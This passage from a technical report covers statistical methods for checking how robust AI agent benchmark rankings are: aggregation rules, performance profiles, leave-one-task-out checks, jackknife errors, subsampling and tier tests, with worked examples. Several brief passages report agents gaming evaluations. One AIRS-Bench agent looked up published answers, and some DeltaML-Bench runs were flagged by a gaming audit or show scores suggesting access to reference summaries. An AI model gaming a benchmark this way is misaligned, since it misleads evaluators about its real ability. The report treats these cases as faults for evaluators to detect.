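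- turn any set of task rankings into a complete overall ranking without circles;
- put X above Y overall whenever every task does;
- order X and Y using only how the tasks order those two;
- prevent any single task from deciding the whole ranking by itself.

Average ranks break the third condition, and pairwise majorities break the first.

Arithmetic means avoid the problem by using the size of the scores as well as their order. B's mean is higher than C's whatever A scores, provided that A's results don't change the other agents' normalised scores. In AIRS-Bench they can, because the worst run sets the bottom of the scale. The sizes also have to be comparable between tasks. Amartya Sen later showed that Arrow's result still holds if each task has its own arbitrary zero and unit. Evaluators who use means therefore face the difficulty of choosing a common scale, but they at least have to state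 their assumptions when they choose it.

### Performance profiles

A single number hides whether an agent is usually close to the best or alternates between excellent and terrible. Dolan and Moré (2002), in *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles*, proposed plotting a curve for each program. For every factor τ, the curve shows

profile(τ) = share of tasks on which the program's time is at most τ times the fastest program's

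At τ = 1, this is the share of tasks on which the program is fastest. For scores where higher is better, the ratio is instead the best score divided by the agent's score. In the table, B and C each come first on two tasks and A on one. B leads at τ = 1.5, but A leads at τ = 2 because it is within a factor of 2 of the best score on every task.

Dolan and Moré compared four programs for solving optimisation problems and also found that the leader changed with the criterion. LOQO was fastest on 61% of the problems in one test set. MINOS was the most efficient choice for solving 75% of them, while SNOPT eventually solved over 90%.

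Profiles limit the influence of any one task. With n tasks, changing the results on one task moves a curve by at most 1/n at any point. Adding or removing a program can have a much larger effect, because it can change the fastest time on many tasks at once.

Gould and Scott (2016), in *A Note on Performance Profiles for Benchmarking Software*, show this with three programs and 207 least-squares problems (fitting equations to data). The program ma97 was fastest on 59% of the problems and diag on 34%. The third, mi35, had the lowest curve at every factor up to 5, so it looked like the worst. But when they removed ma97 and redrew the curves, mi35's curve was above diag's at every factor up to 10. The original curves had correctly shown which program was best, but not which was second. Gould and Scott suggest removing the winner and redrawing the curves to find the runner-up, then repeating this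 until two programs remain.

Agarwal and colleagues use profiles with fixed thresholds instead. Their curves show the share of runs that score above 0.5, above 1, and so on, which doesn't depend on the other agents. If one agent's curve is never below another's, that agent will score at least as high on all three means, the median and the interquartile mean, so choosing among these measures can't reverse their order. Ranks may still favor the other agent, because they compare the agents task by task. In the table, all B's scores are above 0.5 but none is above 1, while A has one score above 1 and four at or below 0.5. Their curves cross, so which agent comes out ahead depends on the rule.

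### Exceptional results in research

The median ranks A last, even though A produced by far the best result in the table. This would be sensible for many uses of AI. Someone giving an agent a routine task cares about how it usually performs, and one excellent result doesn't make up for four mediocre ones.

Research can be different because other people can reuse a discovery. If A's result on task 1 were a much faster way to train language models, it could be worth more than everything B and C did, and the failed attempts would have used only some computing time. The arithmetic mean reflects such a large gain, while medians, interquartile means and ranks mostly discard it. A company worried about AI speeding up its own development should be reluctant to use a rule that ignores the largest speedups.

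Errors and cheating are also most likely to show up in extreme scores, as with the AIRS-Bench run in which the agent looked up the published answers. Inspecting such a run, and disqualifying it if necessary, is better than choosing a rule that removes real discoveries along with the mistakes.

Using the arithmetic mean also assumes that the scale gives exceptional results the right amount of credit. Capping every score at 1 would reduce A's average to 0.58 and put B first, so A's lead depends on the credit it gets for exceeding human performance. A cap is reasonable if the goal is to measure whether agents can match people across a range of tasks, but it removes evidence of whether they can do something people haven't done.

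## Removing one task at a time

An evaluator can measure how much a comparison depends on a particular task by leaving that task out and recalculating the combined scores. Doing this once for every task is called the *leave-one-task-out check*. It works with any rule for combining scores and needs no new runs, so it takes seconds even for a suite that used thousands of GPU-hours.

### The procedure

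Suppose that agents A and B have scores on the same n tasks.

1. Subtract B's score from A's on each task. Call the difference on task i dᵢ.
2. Average the differences. This is A's lead, L.
3. Recalculate the lead n times, leaving out a different task each time.
4. Record the smallest lead, the largest lead and any change of sign.
5. Name the tasks whose removal changes the lead most, and look at what the agents did on them.

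If the combining rule is an arithmetic mean, step 3 has a simple formula:

lead without task i = (n × L − dᵢ) / (n − 1)

Removing task i reverses the order if dᵢ is larger than n × L, the sum of all the differences. In the invented four-task example at the start of this report, A's advantage on task 1 is 46 points, but its differences across all four tasks add up to only 40, so B wins once task 1 is removed.

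With more than two agents, the evaluator repeats the steps for each pair that matters, such as first and second place.

### Claude and Gemini on MLS-Bench

In Lyu and colleagues' published results for MLS-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by an average of 1.20 points across 12 research areas. The table treats each area as a single task.

| Area removed | Claude minus Gemini in that area | Claude's lead without it |
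|---|---|---|
| Structured and causal reasoning | +14.1 | 0.03 |
| Robotics | +13.7 | 0.06 |
| Classical and adaptive learning | +9.5 | 0.45 |
| Optimisation and theory | +7.2 | 0.65 |
| Systems and efficiency | +3.9 | 0.95 |
| Reinforcement learning | +1.3 | 1.19 |
| Vision and generation | −3.2 | 1.60 |
| Time series | −4.9 | 1.75 |
| Trustworthy learning | −5.9 | 1.85 |
| AI for science | −6.2 | 1.87 |
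| Deep learning | −6.3 | 1.88 |
| Language models | −8.8 | 2.11 |

Claude stays ahead of Gemini whichever single area is removed, but only barely when that area is causal reasoning. Summed across all areas, Claude's lead is 14.4 points, and causal reasoning accounts for 14.1 of them. Removing both causal reasoning and robotics puts Gemini ahead by 1.34 points. Of the 66 possible pairs of areas, removing any one of ten would reverse the order.

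### The jackknife standard error

The *jackknife* turns the n recalculated leads into a standard error. If L₍ᵢ₎ is the lead without task i, and L̄ is the average of these leads,

SE = √[ (n − 1)/n × sum of (L₍ᵢ₎ − L̄)² ]

Any two of the recalculated leads share almost all their tasks, so they differ much less than leads from two separate suites would. The factor (n − 1)/n makes up for this because it is far larger than the factor in the usual standard error formula.

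For an arithmetic mean, L̄ equals L, and the formula in the previous section of steps gives

L₍ᵢ₎ − L = (L − dᵢ) / (n − 1)

Substituting this into the jackknife formula gives

SE = √[ sum of (dᵢ − L)² / (n(n − 1)) ] = s/√n

where s is the standard deviation of the differences. This is the ordinary standard error of a set of paired differences, so for a mean the jackknife adds nothing new. It is more useful for smooth rules without such a simple formula, such as the ratio of two agents' harmonic means.

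On MLS-Bench, s is 8.27 points and the standard error is 8.27/√12 = 2.39. Claude's lead is half a standard error, with a 95% interval from about −4.1 to 6.5. No single removal reverses the order, but the results don't establish that Claude is better.

This standard error treats the 12 areas as a sample. If only these 12 matter, the uncertainty comes only from the choice of tasks within each area. This uncertainty is generally smaller, but calculating it requires scores on individual tasks.

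### Why surviving every removal proves little

For an arithmetic mean, the leave-one-task-out check is a weaker test than the standard error. If removing one task can reverse a lead, the lead is at most one standard error, so it was already unconvincing. The lead equals its standard error in the extreme case, where an agent is ahead on one task and tied on all the others.

A lead is more likely to survive the removal of any one task when the suite is larger, because each task counts for less. Suppose two systems are compared on 140 tasks scored from 0 to 100, and the differences between their scores have a standard deviation of 24 points. An average lead of 0.6 points adds up to 84 points over the whole suite, so removing one task could reverse the lead only if the leading system was ahead by more than 84 points on that task. But the standard error of the average is about 2 points, more than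 three times the lead, so the lead could still be due to the choice of tasks.

The range of the recalculated leads is also much narrower than a confidence interval. *The Organization of Inference* (2026) compares two AI workflows on 33 tasks and finds a difference of −6.8 percentage points. Leaving out one task at a time gives values between −7.6 and −6.0, while the 95% confidence interval is about five times as wide, from −11.1 to −2.8. The difference is convincing because the confidence interval excludes zero. A much smaller difference could have an equally narrow range of recalculated values even if its confidence interval included zero.

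Hardy and colleagues had this problem when they removed models instead of tasks. They compared their own method of summarising a model's ability with a simple average, measuring how well each agreed with results on outside benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs to fix, their method's agreement was higher by 0.22 on Kendall's tau. The advantage stayed between 0.13 and 0.26 whichever one of the 20 models they left out, but a confidence interval for it included zero. They describe such ranges as a check on how much any single model influences the result, and warn against reading them as confidence intervals.

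### Medians and final ranks

The jackknife works when removing a task changes the result slightly, in proportion to how unusual that task is, but medians and final ranks don't change in this way.

The median of the 12 differences between Claude and Gemini is −0.95, halfway between the middle two values, −3.2 and +1.3. Removing any of the six areas where Claude leads gives a median of −3.2, and removing any of the other six gives +1.3. The jackknife standard error, calculated from these two medians, is 7.5. If the middle values had been −1.0 and −0.9, the median would have been the same but the standard error would have been 0.17. The standard error depends entirely on the gap between the middle two values, and it remains erratic even with many more tasks.

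The jackknife usually understates the uncertainty in final ranks. Claude is first in all 12 recalculated MLS-Bench rankings, so the jackknife standard error of its rank is zero, even though its lead is only half a standard error. The jackknife does work for the average of an agent's ranks on the separate tasks, because that is a mean. For medians and final ranks, drawing many random sets of tasks is a better method.

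### Inspecting the influential tasks

The check is useful mainly because it shows evaluators which tasks to examine. Moukpe and colleagues publish average scores for every task in DeltaML-Bench. In six-hour runs with the standard scaffold, Claude Sonnet 4 improves on the published results by an average of 3.20% and GPT-5 by 2.63%. Claude Sonnet 4's lead is 0.58 points, with a standard error of 1.94.

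| Tasks removed | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 | Claude's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.20 | 2.63 | +0.58 |
| Hospital records | 1.99 | 2.68 | −0.69 |
| News summaries | 3.27 | 1.27 | +2.00 |
| Both | 2.04 | 1.30 | +0.73 |

Removing a task on hospital records reverses the order of Claude and GPT-5. Claude's average improvement on that task is 60%, while GPT-5 shows none. Three of Claude's four runs succeeded, and the audit for gaming the scoring flagged none of them, so the advantage looks real and repeatable.

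GPT-5's result on summarising news articles, the task with the largest effect in the other direction, looks much more suspicious. Its average improvement is 66%, but only one of its four runs succeeded, so that run must have improved on the published result by about 265%. The published score is 27.4 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with reference summaries on a scale up to 100. An improvement of 265% brings it to 100. A perfect score would require summaries that essentially reproduce the references, so either the run had access to them or something went wrong with the scoring. The audit flagged none of GPT-5's runs on this task.

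Removing the hospital task reverses the order only if the summarisation task is kept. Claude's lead therefore looks fragile because of the summarisation result, which is probably an error.

An evaluator shouldn't drop a task just because it strongly affects the ranking. Claude's results on hospital records are as legitimate as any others, and deleting them would bias the comparison towards GPT-5. An evaluator can remove or rerun a task if inspection finds a fault that would justify doing the same to a task with no effect on the ranking.

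The check gives a different answer when the score is the share of successful runs. Claude succeeds in 24.5% of runs and GPT-5 in 9.4%, a lead of 15.1 points, and removing any single task leaves Claude at least 13.3 points ahead. One exceptional result can't dominate this score because no task can count for more than 100 points. But removing one task at a time can't reveal a problem that affects many tasks. One of the two tasks that contribute most to Claude's lead involves finding defects in industrial products. All four of Claude's runs on that task count as successes, but the audit flagged all four, compared with a third of Claude's runs overall.

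### Removing the worst few

Removing tasks one at a time can fail to reveal that a comparison depends on a small group of tasks, such as the robotics and causal reasoning tasks on MLS-Bench. A stricter test is to find the smallest set of tasks whose removal would reverse the order.

When the overall score is an arithmetic mean, it is easy to find the fewest tasks whose removal erases a model's lead. The evaluator sorts the tasks by the leader's margin over the other model and removes them, largest margin first, until the lead disappears. Removing two of the 12 tasks in MLS-Bench erases Claude's lead over Gemini, and removing one of the 48 in DeltaML-Bench erases its lead over GPT-5.

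Some leads survive the removal of many more tasks. In six-hour runs on DeltaML-Bench, replacing the standard scaffold with ARG, the search-based scaffold, raises GPT-5's average improvement from 2.6% to 10.3%. Reversing this result would require removing the 18 tasks most favourable to ARG. However, removing only the top four reduces ARG's lead from 7.7 percentage points to 2.4, so the size of the lead is less secure than its direction.

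More complicated estimates require a search. A dataset of 400 items has over a billion subsets of four, and at one second per analysis it would take 33 years to try them all. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, proposed a fast approximation:

1. Give every item a weight of 1, so that removing an item means changing its weight to 0.
2. Calculate how fast the result changes as each weight changes. This is the item's *influence score*.
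3. Sort the items by influence score and add up the scores of the most influential ones until the predicted change is large enough to reverse the conclusion.
4. Remove those items and redo the whole analysis to confirm the reversal.

In a study of small loans in Mexico that covered about 16,500 households, access to loans appeared to reduce business profits by $4.55 every two weeks, with a standard error of $5.88. Removing one household changed the estimate to a gain of $0.40. Removing 15 changed it to a gain of $7.03 with a standard error of $2.55, which is statistically significant. Some findings from other studies still held after 5% or even 10% of the data was removed.

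The original estimate in the Mexican study was not significant, so it isn't surprising that its sign was fragile. More surprisingly, Broderick and colleagues also overturned significant results by removing less than 1% of the data. Standard errors shrink as a dataset grows, but 1% of a larger dataset contains more items. If k items are removed from n, the largest lead they could possibly reverse, measured in standard errors, is

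√[ k(n − 1)/(n − k) ]

With 10,000 items, removing 1% could reverse a lead of up to 10 standard errors in the most lopsided case. In a suite of 48 tasks, 1% is less than half a task, so the number of removals is more informative than the percentage. By the same formula, reversing a lead of two standard errors takes at least four removals in a suite of ten or more tasks.

The approximation works only for results that change smoothly with the task weights, which excludes medians and final ranks. Benchmark suites are usually small enough to search directly. A 75-task suite has about 1.2 million subsets of four, and recalculating a median for each is quick because it doesn't require rerunning the agents.

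### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, applied this method to chatbot rankings. On Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. The platform fits ratings to the votes with a statistical model closely related to Elo. The researchers looked for the fewest votes whose removal would change which language model ranked first, and checked each reversal by recalculating all the ratings.

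| Ranking, based on human votes | Votes removed to change first place | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

In both of the votes removed from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4-1106-preview lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing the votes moved it above another version of GPT-4. Huang and colleagues had a stronger model judge the same answers, and it labeled both votes atypical.

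They suggest that MT-bench's ranking is more robust because it has 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges. It also ranks only six models, so its top two may simply be further apart. Close rankings can change easily in other fields too. In the same kind of ranking of NBA teams, removing 17 of 109,892 games was enough to change the top team.

This result comes from removing votes rather than tasks, but it shows that a large dataset doesn't by itself make first place meaningful. When the top position depends on two votes in 57,000, the leading models are best treated as tied. Other parts of the ranking may still be reliable, because reversing the order of two models with widely separated ratings would take many more removals.

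If the data are a random sample, a standard error describes the risk better than worst-case removal does, because losing exactly the two most damaging votes by accident is unlikely. But as *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) points out, standard errors and similar tools assume independent draws from the population of interest. Benchmark curators choose tasks by licence, compute requirements and ease of grading, and these filters could easily exclude several tasks that favour the same agent. Broderick and colleagues recommend more caution about applying a fragile result to a somewhat different population (for a benchmark, a different set of tasks), but they don't advise discarding it.

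### Removing whole groups

Evaluators should remove similar tasks together. DeltaML-Bench has three tasks on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing photographs, and three on Kvasir-SEG, a set of medical images. If an agent has an unusual advantage with one of these datasets, removing only one of its tasks leaves two others that still raise the agent's overall score. Evaluators can group tasks by dataset, research area, original source or code library.

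If the groups have equal weight, the same formulas apply with groups in place of tasks. The MLS-Bench calculation did this with research areas as the groups. If the groups differ in size and are weighted by their number of tasks, the evaluator has to recalculate the average over the remaining tasks after removing each group. A standard error based on only four or five groups is very rough, but seeing which group changes the result is still useful.

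When a collection contains several benchmarks, each benchmark can be treated as a group of tasks and removed as a whole. Hardy and colleagues analysed nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covers 54 models and 13 scaffolds, then repeated the analysis, leaving out one benchmark each time. Uncertainty increased most when they left out CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents reproduce the results of scientific papers. Without it, the ratio of lasting differences between models to measurement error fell below 2, the bottom of a range they borrowed from laboratory science as a rough guide.

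CORE-Bench Hard has 45 tasks, compared with 307 for USACO, a benchmark of programming problems. It has so much influence because it separates good models from bad ones unusually well and has results for 56 combinations of model and scaffold, the most of any of the nine benchmarks. Removing one combination of benchmark and scaffold at a time showed that most of the effect came from CORE Agent, a scaffold built for this benchmark. So a group can be influential even if removing it doesn't favour a particular model, because the remaining data may be too noisy to rank the models.

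Removing a group can also break the links between results. Most scaffolds on the leaderboard appear in only one benchmark. AssistantBench is the only benchmark that connects the scaffolds used for Online-Mind2Web, a web browsing benchmark, to those used elsewhere. Without AssistantBench, the statistical model cannot directly separate the effect of Online-Mind2Web's scaffolds from the effect of Online-Mind2Web itself.

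Removing a single model had much less effect. Hardy and colleagues estimated that differences in task difficulty account for about 33% of the variation in results. This share stayed between 32.0% and 33.4% whichever model they removed, but ranged from 28.2% to 36.5% when they removed combinations of benchmark and scaffold. The leaderboard has many models that provide similar information, but few benchmarks that could replace CORE-Bench Hard.

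### Published checks

Papers on research agents rarely seem to report such checks. The most thorough example is *Unsatz* (2026), a benchmark of scientific discovery in which agents try to work out the program behind each of 80 artificial worlds from 20 domains. GPT stays first and Claude second in all 21,699 possible ways of removing one to five domains. *Unsatz* also reports separate intervals for new worlds within the same domains and for new domains.

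*MLE-World* (2026) reports enough detail for readers to remove a task from one comparison, though it doesn't do so itself. It tests agents on 17 tasks from MLE-bench, one of which accounts for more than half of all the gold medals. AIDE wins gold in 11.8% of its runs (six medals), and a variant called Fusion does so in 5.9% (three medals). Three of AIDE's medals and two of Fusion's came from that one task. Because both agents do well on it, removing it only reduces AIDE's lead from 5.9 points to 4.2. Switching from gold medals to average percentile makes a bigger difference, putting Fusion ahead by 10.4 points.

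Other papers on agents apply the same idea to conclusions that aren't rankings. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) looks for lasting differences in how agents behave, and repeats the entire analysis 12 times, leaving out a different type of task each time. This is stricter than recalculating a final average, because the choice of which traits to study could have depended on one type of task.

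*Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026) removes items from the grading instead. It measures whether agents visit the web pages needed for a decision, then recalculates the scores without each required page in turn. If the score is simply the share of required pages visited, the average of the recalculated scores always equals the original score, so this match is not evidence, as the paper claims, that no single page has too much influence. The average of the 12 recalculated leads on MLS-Bench also exactly equals the original lead of 1.20, although two of them are almost zero. The spread of the recalculated scores shows how much influence single pages have, and for the web agents it is large. Removing one page changes scores by about 7 points on tasks with five to ten required pages, and by 26 on tasks with three or four.

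## Drawing random subsets of tasks

Removing one task leaves almost the whole suite in place. To find out how much a ranking depends on the selection as a whole, evaluators can use *task subsampling*, which means drawing many random subsets of the tasks and ranking the agents on each one. Like the leave-one-task-out check, it needs no new runs.

### The procedure

1. Choose a subset size k, smaller than the suite's n tasks.
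2. Draw k tasks at random without replacement, so that no task appears twice.
3. Rank all the agents on those tasks with the benchmark's usual scoring rule.
4. Calculate Kendall's tau or Spearman's rho between this ranking and the full suite's, and note which agent came first.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several hundred times, then do the same for other values of k.
6. Plot the median agreement against k, with a band that covers the middle 95% of draws.

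All agents must face the same k tasks in each draw, so that task difficulty cancels.

*fNIRSAtlas* (2026), a benchmark for classifying brain activity measured with near-infrared light, applies this procedure to ten models and 22 tasks. For k = 2 it uses all 231 possible pairs of tasks, and for k = 5 it draws 1,000 of the 26,334 possible subsets. The median rho with five tasks is 0.92, but the middle 95% of draws ranges from 0.67 to 0.99. An older benchmark shares five of the tasks, and rho on those five is 0.78.

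The worst subsets can be much worse than the band suggests. *Cheap IR Evaluation* (2020), a study of how researchers test search engines, found two sets of 100 search topics that produced almost opposite rankings of the systems, even though they shared about 40 topics. Such subsets are extremely rare, so random draws would almost never find them.

### Subsampling, bootstraps and split halves

Evaluators also redraw tasks in two other ways, which answer different questions.

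| Method | What the evaluator draws | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Subsampling | k of the n tasks, without replacement | How well would a smaller suite reproduce the full ranking? |
| Task bootstrap | n tasks, with replacement | How much might the ranking have differed with another suite of the same size and kind? |
| Split halves | Two halves with no tasks in common | Do separate sets of similar tasks give the same ranking? |

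A bootstrap sample contains some tasks more than once and leaves others out. In a large suite, about 63% of the tasks appear at least once. *UnityBench-Mini3D* (2026), which tests agents on making 3D games, has 77 tasks, about as many as MLE-bench. It reports results from 100,000 bootstrap samples, each with the original number of tasks from every category. The leading agent came first in only 32% of the samples, but in the top three in 79%.

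With split halves, the agreement applies to suites half as long as the real one. If r is the correlation between agents' scores on the two halves, the Spearman–Brown formula estimates what it would be between two suites of full length:

full-length correlation = 2r / (1 + r)

The Spearman-Brown formula estimates the reliability of a full suite of tasks from the correlation between its halves, so a correlation of 0.80 between halves becomes 0.89 for the full suite. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) applies the formula to repeated trials of the same questions, but it works for tasks too. The formula isn't valid for Kendall's tau, so it can't be used to adjust the tau of about 0.8 that Dong and colleagues report between halves of ALE-Bench. That figure describes suites of 20 tasks, and rankings from suites of the full 40 would agree somewhat more closely.

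### Why agreement always rises to 1

Evaluators compare each subset with the full suite it came from, so the two share more tasks as k grows and are identical at k = n. Agreement would reach 1 even if every score were random, so high agreement when k is close to n is no evidence that new tasks would give the same ranking.

MLS-Bench shows how misleading this can be. Claude Opus 4.6 leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by only half a standard error when each of the 12 research areas counts as one task. For each subset size, the table shows the share of all subsets in which Claude is ahead.

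| Areas in the subset | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsets in which Claude leads | 50% | 60% | 69% | 78% | 85% | 100% | 100% |

Claude leads Gemini in only about 70% of bootstrap resamples. In 62% of the 462 ways to split the areas into two halves, Claude leads in one half and Gemini in the other. The 62% figure exaggerates the disagreement when two models score this closely. If they were exactly tied overall, a lead for Claude in one half would always mean a lead for Gemini in the other.

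A formula shows which part of a subsampling curve is useful. If s is the standard deviation of the differences between two agents across tasks, the average difference in a random subset varies around the full suite's average with a standard deviation of

(s/√k) × √(1 − k/n)

The second factor comes from the overlap and falls to zero as k approaches n. At k = n/2 the expression equals s/√n, the standard error of the full suite. A half-size subset's result therefore differs from the full result by about as much as the full result differs from the average over all tasks of the same kind. This is why Claude's 69% with six areas is so close to the bootstrap's 70%. Agreement at half size roughly shows how far one can trust the full ranking, while agreement with larger subsets is increasingly due to overlap.

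Psychologists have the same problem with shortened intelligence tests. *Short Forms of Wechsler Scales Assessing the Intellectually Gifted Children* notes that a short form shares its measurement errors with the full test that contains it, which inflates the correlation between them. The paper applies a correction for this.

Comparing rankings on separate sets of tasks avoids the overlap between a subset and the full set. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports both kinds of comparison for 25 combinations of model and settings. The rankings on its 80 held-out tasks and its 160 public tasks, which are separate sets, agree with a tau of 0.87. Rankings on random subsets of 40 public tasks agree with the ranking on the full set with a tau of 0.88. Forty tasks are very unlikely to predict a ranking on new tasks better than 80 do, so the overlap probably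 accounts for much of the 0.88.

Random subsets are still useful as a baseline for judging other reduced suites. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) removes flawed questions from a truthfulness benchmark, which leaves 476 of 790 pairs of answers. The ranking of 14 models on the cleaned version agrees with the original at a rho of 0.915. Random subsets of 476 pairs average 0.961, and only 8% of them agree less well than the cleaned version, so removing the flawed questions changed the ranking more than removing the same number of pairs at random usually does.

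### Up to 30 tasks from each of nine benchmarks

Hardy and colleagues drew random subsets of tasks from the nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. For each subset size k, they drew k tasks per benchmark 500 times, averaged each model's scores within each benchmark and then across benchmarks, and compared the resulting model ranking with the ranking from all the tasks.

| Tasks per benchmark | Average rho | Lowest rho | Top model stays first | Average change in rank | Cost saved |
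|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.790 | 0.584 | 64% | 7.2 places | 94% |
| 10 | 0.891 | 0.804 | 76% | 5.1 | 88% |
| 15 | 0.932 | 0.870 | 83% | 4.1 | 82% |
| 20 | 0.954 | 0.915 | 91% | 3.3 | 76% |
| 30 | 0.976 | 0.957 | 99% | 2.4 | 63% |

With 15 tasks per benchmark, or 135 in total, even the worst of the 500 draws has a rho of 0.870. But the top model loses first place in one draw out of six, and the average model moves by four places. This many tasks is probably enough for choosing a shortlist of good models, but it is not enough for naming the best one. Some research suites have fewer than 15 tasks in total. Random draws vary enough that *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) recommends choosing tasks of medium difficulty instead.

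The 99% in the last row is largely due to overlap between the subsets and the full benchmarks. The benchmarks have between 33 and 307 tasks, so a draw of 30 includes 91% of AssistantBench, 67% of CORE-Bench Hard and 60% of two others. On these four benchmarks, the subset results could hardly differ from the full results.

Subsampling also can't reveal a fault shared by the subset and full rankings. Only nine of the 54 models have results on every benchmark. If a model ranks too high because nobody ran it on the hardest benchmarks, it will also rank too high in nearly every draw. Hardy and colleagues say that agreement between the two rankings shows only that the subset retains the information in the full ranking, not that the full ranking is valid. Their variance decomposition, which also allows for new scaffolds and benchmarks, gives a less favourable result.

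### Why first place can be unstable

Rank correlations barely change when the order shifts at the top of a long list. If the top two of 54 models swap places, Spearman's rho falls from 1 to 0.9999. With five models, the same swap lowers it to 0.9.

Long lists also contain many pairs of models that are easy to order. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134 entries on the leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks. It reported KR-20, a measure of internal consistency that resembles an average over all possible split halves. KR-20 was 0.994 for all 134 entries, 0.722 for the top 20 and 0.475 for the top ten. The top ten agents all solve the same 285 tasks and fail the same 51, so only the other 164 can separate any of them. The top two agents' results differ on only 36 tasks.

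An evaluator who cares about the leaders should therefore repeat the analysis on the leaders alone and report how often each comes first. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) did this in *SOTA or Luck?* for a 173-entry version of the same leaderboard. The two tied leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of samples, and the third-place agent in 26.4%.

Xu and colleagues used a modified bootstrap because the ordinary one is unreliable when agents are nearly tied. Ordinary bootstrap samples vary around the observed scores, so a lead that came from luck carries over into them as if it were real. Xu and colleagues drew 268 tasks with replacement instead of 500, which makes the samples noisier and reduces the influence of small observed gaps on which agent wins. They tested the method on simulated models with true success rates of 50.0% and 50.5%. The better model came first in 54% of the samples,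 which fairly reflects how close the models were, since the worse one won 43% of the simulated benchmarks outright. With a true gap of ten points, the better model came first in 97% of the samples. Smaller samples can hide real differences, though. With 41 tasks per sample, the better model's share fell from 97% to 81%.

The top agent's score also tends to be too high, because the agent that comes first has usually had some luck with the tasks. Xu and colleagues split each of 14 benchmarks into random halves 200 times, picked the top model on one half and checked its score on the other. The two scores differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points, and a correction for lucky selection removed about 70% of the difference. They estimate that the leaders' score of 79.2% on the full SWE-bench Verified is 0.9 points too high. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of the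 increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

### Tiers instead of ranks

If the data can't support an exact order, evaluators can publish tiers instead. Dong and colleagues form tiers by working down the ranking, starting with the top agent as leader of the first tier. Each later agent joins the current tier unless it is significantly worse than that tier's leader, in which case it becomes the leader of a new tier.

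Testing each agent against the leader with an ordinary significance test would produce too many tiers, because the leader is partly there by luck. Dong and colleagues therefore test all pairs of agents together:

1. For each pair, calculate the average difference across tasks and divide it by its standard error.
2. Shuffle the agents' names at random within each task, which removes any real difference between them, and repeat step 1.
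3. Record the largest value among all the pairs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The value that only 5% of the shuffles exceed is the threshold for a significant difference.
5. Set aside the pairs above the threshold and repeat the test on the rest, which now face a lower threshold. Stop when no more pairs pass.

The chance of splitting equally good agents into separate tiers is then about 5%. In simulations with ten equally good agents, it was 3–6%, compared with 11–24% when a common correction was applied only to the comparisons made while moving down the ranking.

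On MLE-bench, with 27 models and 74 of the contests, the top ten form four tiers when scored by medals. The top ten on SWE-bench Verified form one tier, even though that benchmark has almost seven times as many tasks. Their scores span 3.6 points, which is less than the gap of about 6.3 points that the test can reliably detect there. In September 2024, the top ten on SWE-bench Verified spanned 19.2 points and formed three tiers. The number of tiers therefore depends on how far apart the agents are as well as on the number of tasks.

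Tiers can also change with the tasks. When Dong and colleagues bootstrapped the tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the top ten split into two tiers in 59% of the samples. That figure probably overstates the instability. Each sample adds noise to the luck already in the observed scores, and the test finds significant differences too easily because it counts repeated tasks as independent evidence. Still, the single tier is not much more reliable than a close ranking would be.

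Tiers also depend on the rule used to define them. Liu and colleagues compared the top 30 entries on SWE-bench Verified and found three tiers with an uncorrected test, but two after correcting for the number of comparisons. Xu and colleagues calculated a range of plausible ranks for each of their 173 entries and grouped entries whose ranges all included the same rank. The top tier had 13 entries when each range covered 80% of the samples, 24 at 95% and 29 at 99%. Tier counts from two papers are comparable only if both used the same rule.

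Agents in the same tier aren't necessarily equal. Agent B may be too close to A to separate, and C too close to B, even though A is clearly better than C. None of the 29 neighbouring pairs in Liu and colleagues' top 30 differ significantly, but 194 of all 435 pairs do before correction for multiple comparisons. A shortage of tasks can also put agents of very different ability in one tier. Xu and colleagues compared 81 models on LiveBench, a general test of language models. The top tier contained one model when they used all 318 tasks, and 19 when they used only the 50 tasks about following instructions.

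## Estimating how many tasks a ranking needs

Redrawing tasks shows how stable an existing suite's ranking is, but a curator planning a new suite has to choose its size in advance. The right size depends mainly on the smallest difference between agents that the suite should detect.

### The formula for two agents

Suppose that agents A and B attempt the same n tasks. Let d be the true gap between them, meaning the average difference over all tasks of this kind, and let s be the standard deviation of the differences from task to task. The number of tasks needed is

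n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

The first constant limits false alarms. If the agents are equally good, A's average lead over n tasks still varies around zero with a standard error of s/√n. In 5% of suites, it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero in either direction. Evaluators who call a lead significant only beyond that point therefore have a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists.

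The second constant, 0.84, limits how often evaluators miss a real difference. If the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of all suites would show a smaller lead, and evaluators using them would miss the difference. To detect it 80% of the time, they need a gap 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. So d has to equal 2.8 × s/√n, and solving for n gives the formula.

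The 5% false-alarm rate and the 80% chance of detecting a real difference are conventions. Sakai (2015) points out in *Topic set size design* that they imply a false alarm is four times as serious as a miss. Raising the chance of detection from 80% to 90% takes about a third more tasks.

On a pass/fail task with one run each, the difference between two agents' scores is 1, 0 or −1. If they disagree on a share q of the tasks, then s² = q − d². The examples here assume s = 0.5, which is roughly right for agents that disagree on a quarter of the tasks. Detecting a 20-point gap then takes 49 tasks, and each halving of the gap quadruples that number, to 196 for a 10-point gap and 784 for a 5-point gap.

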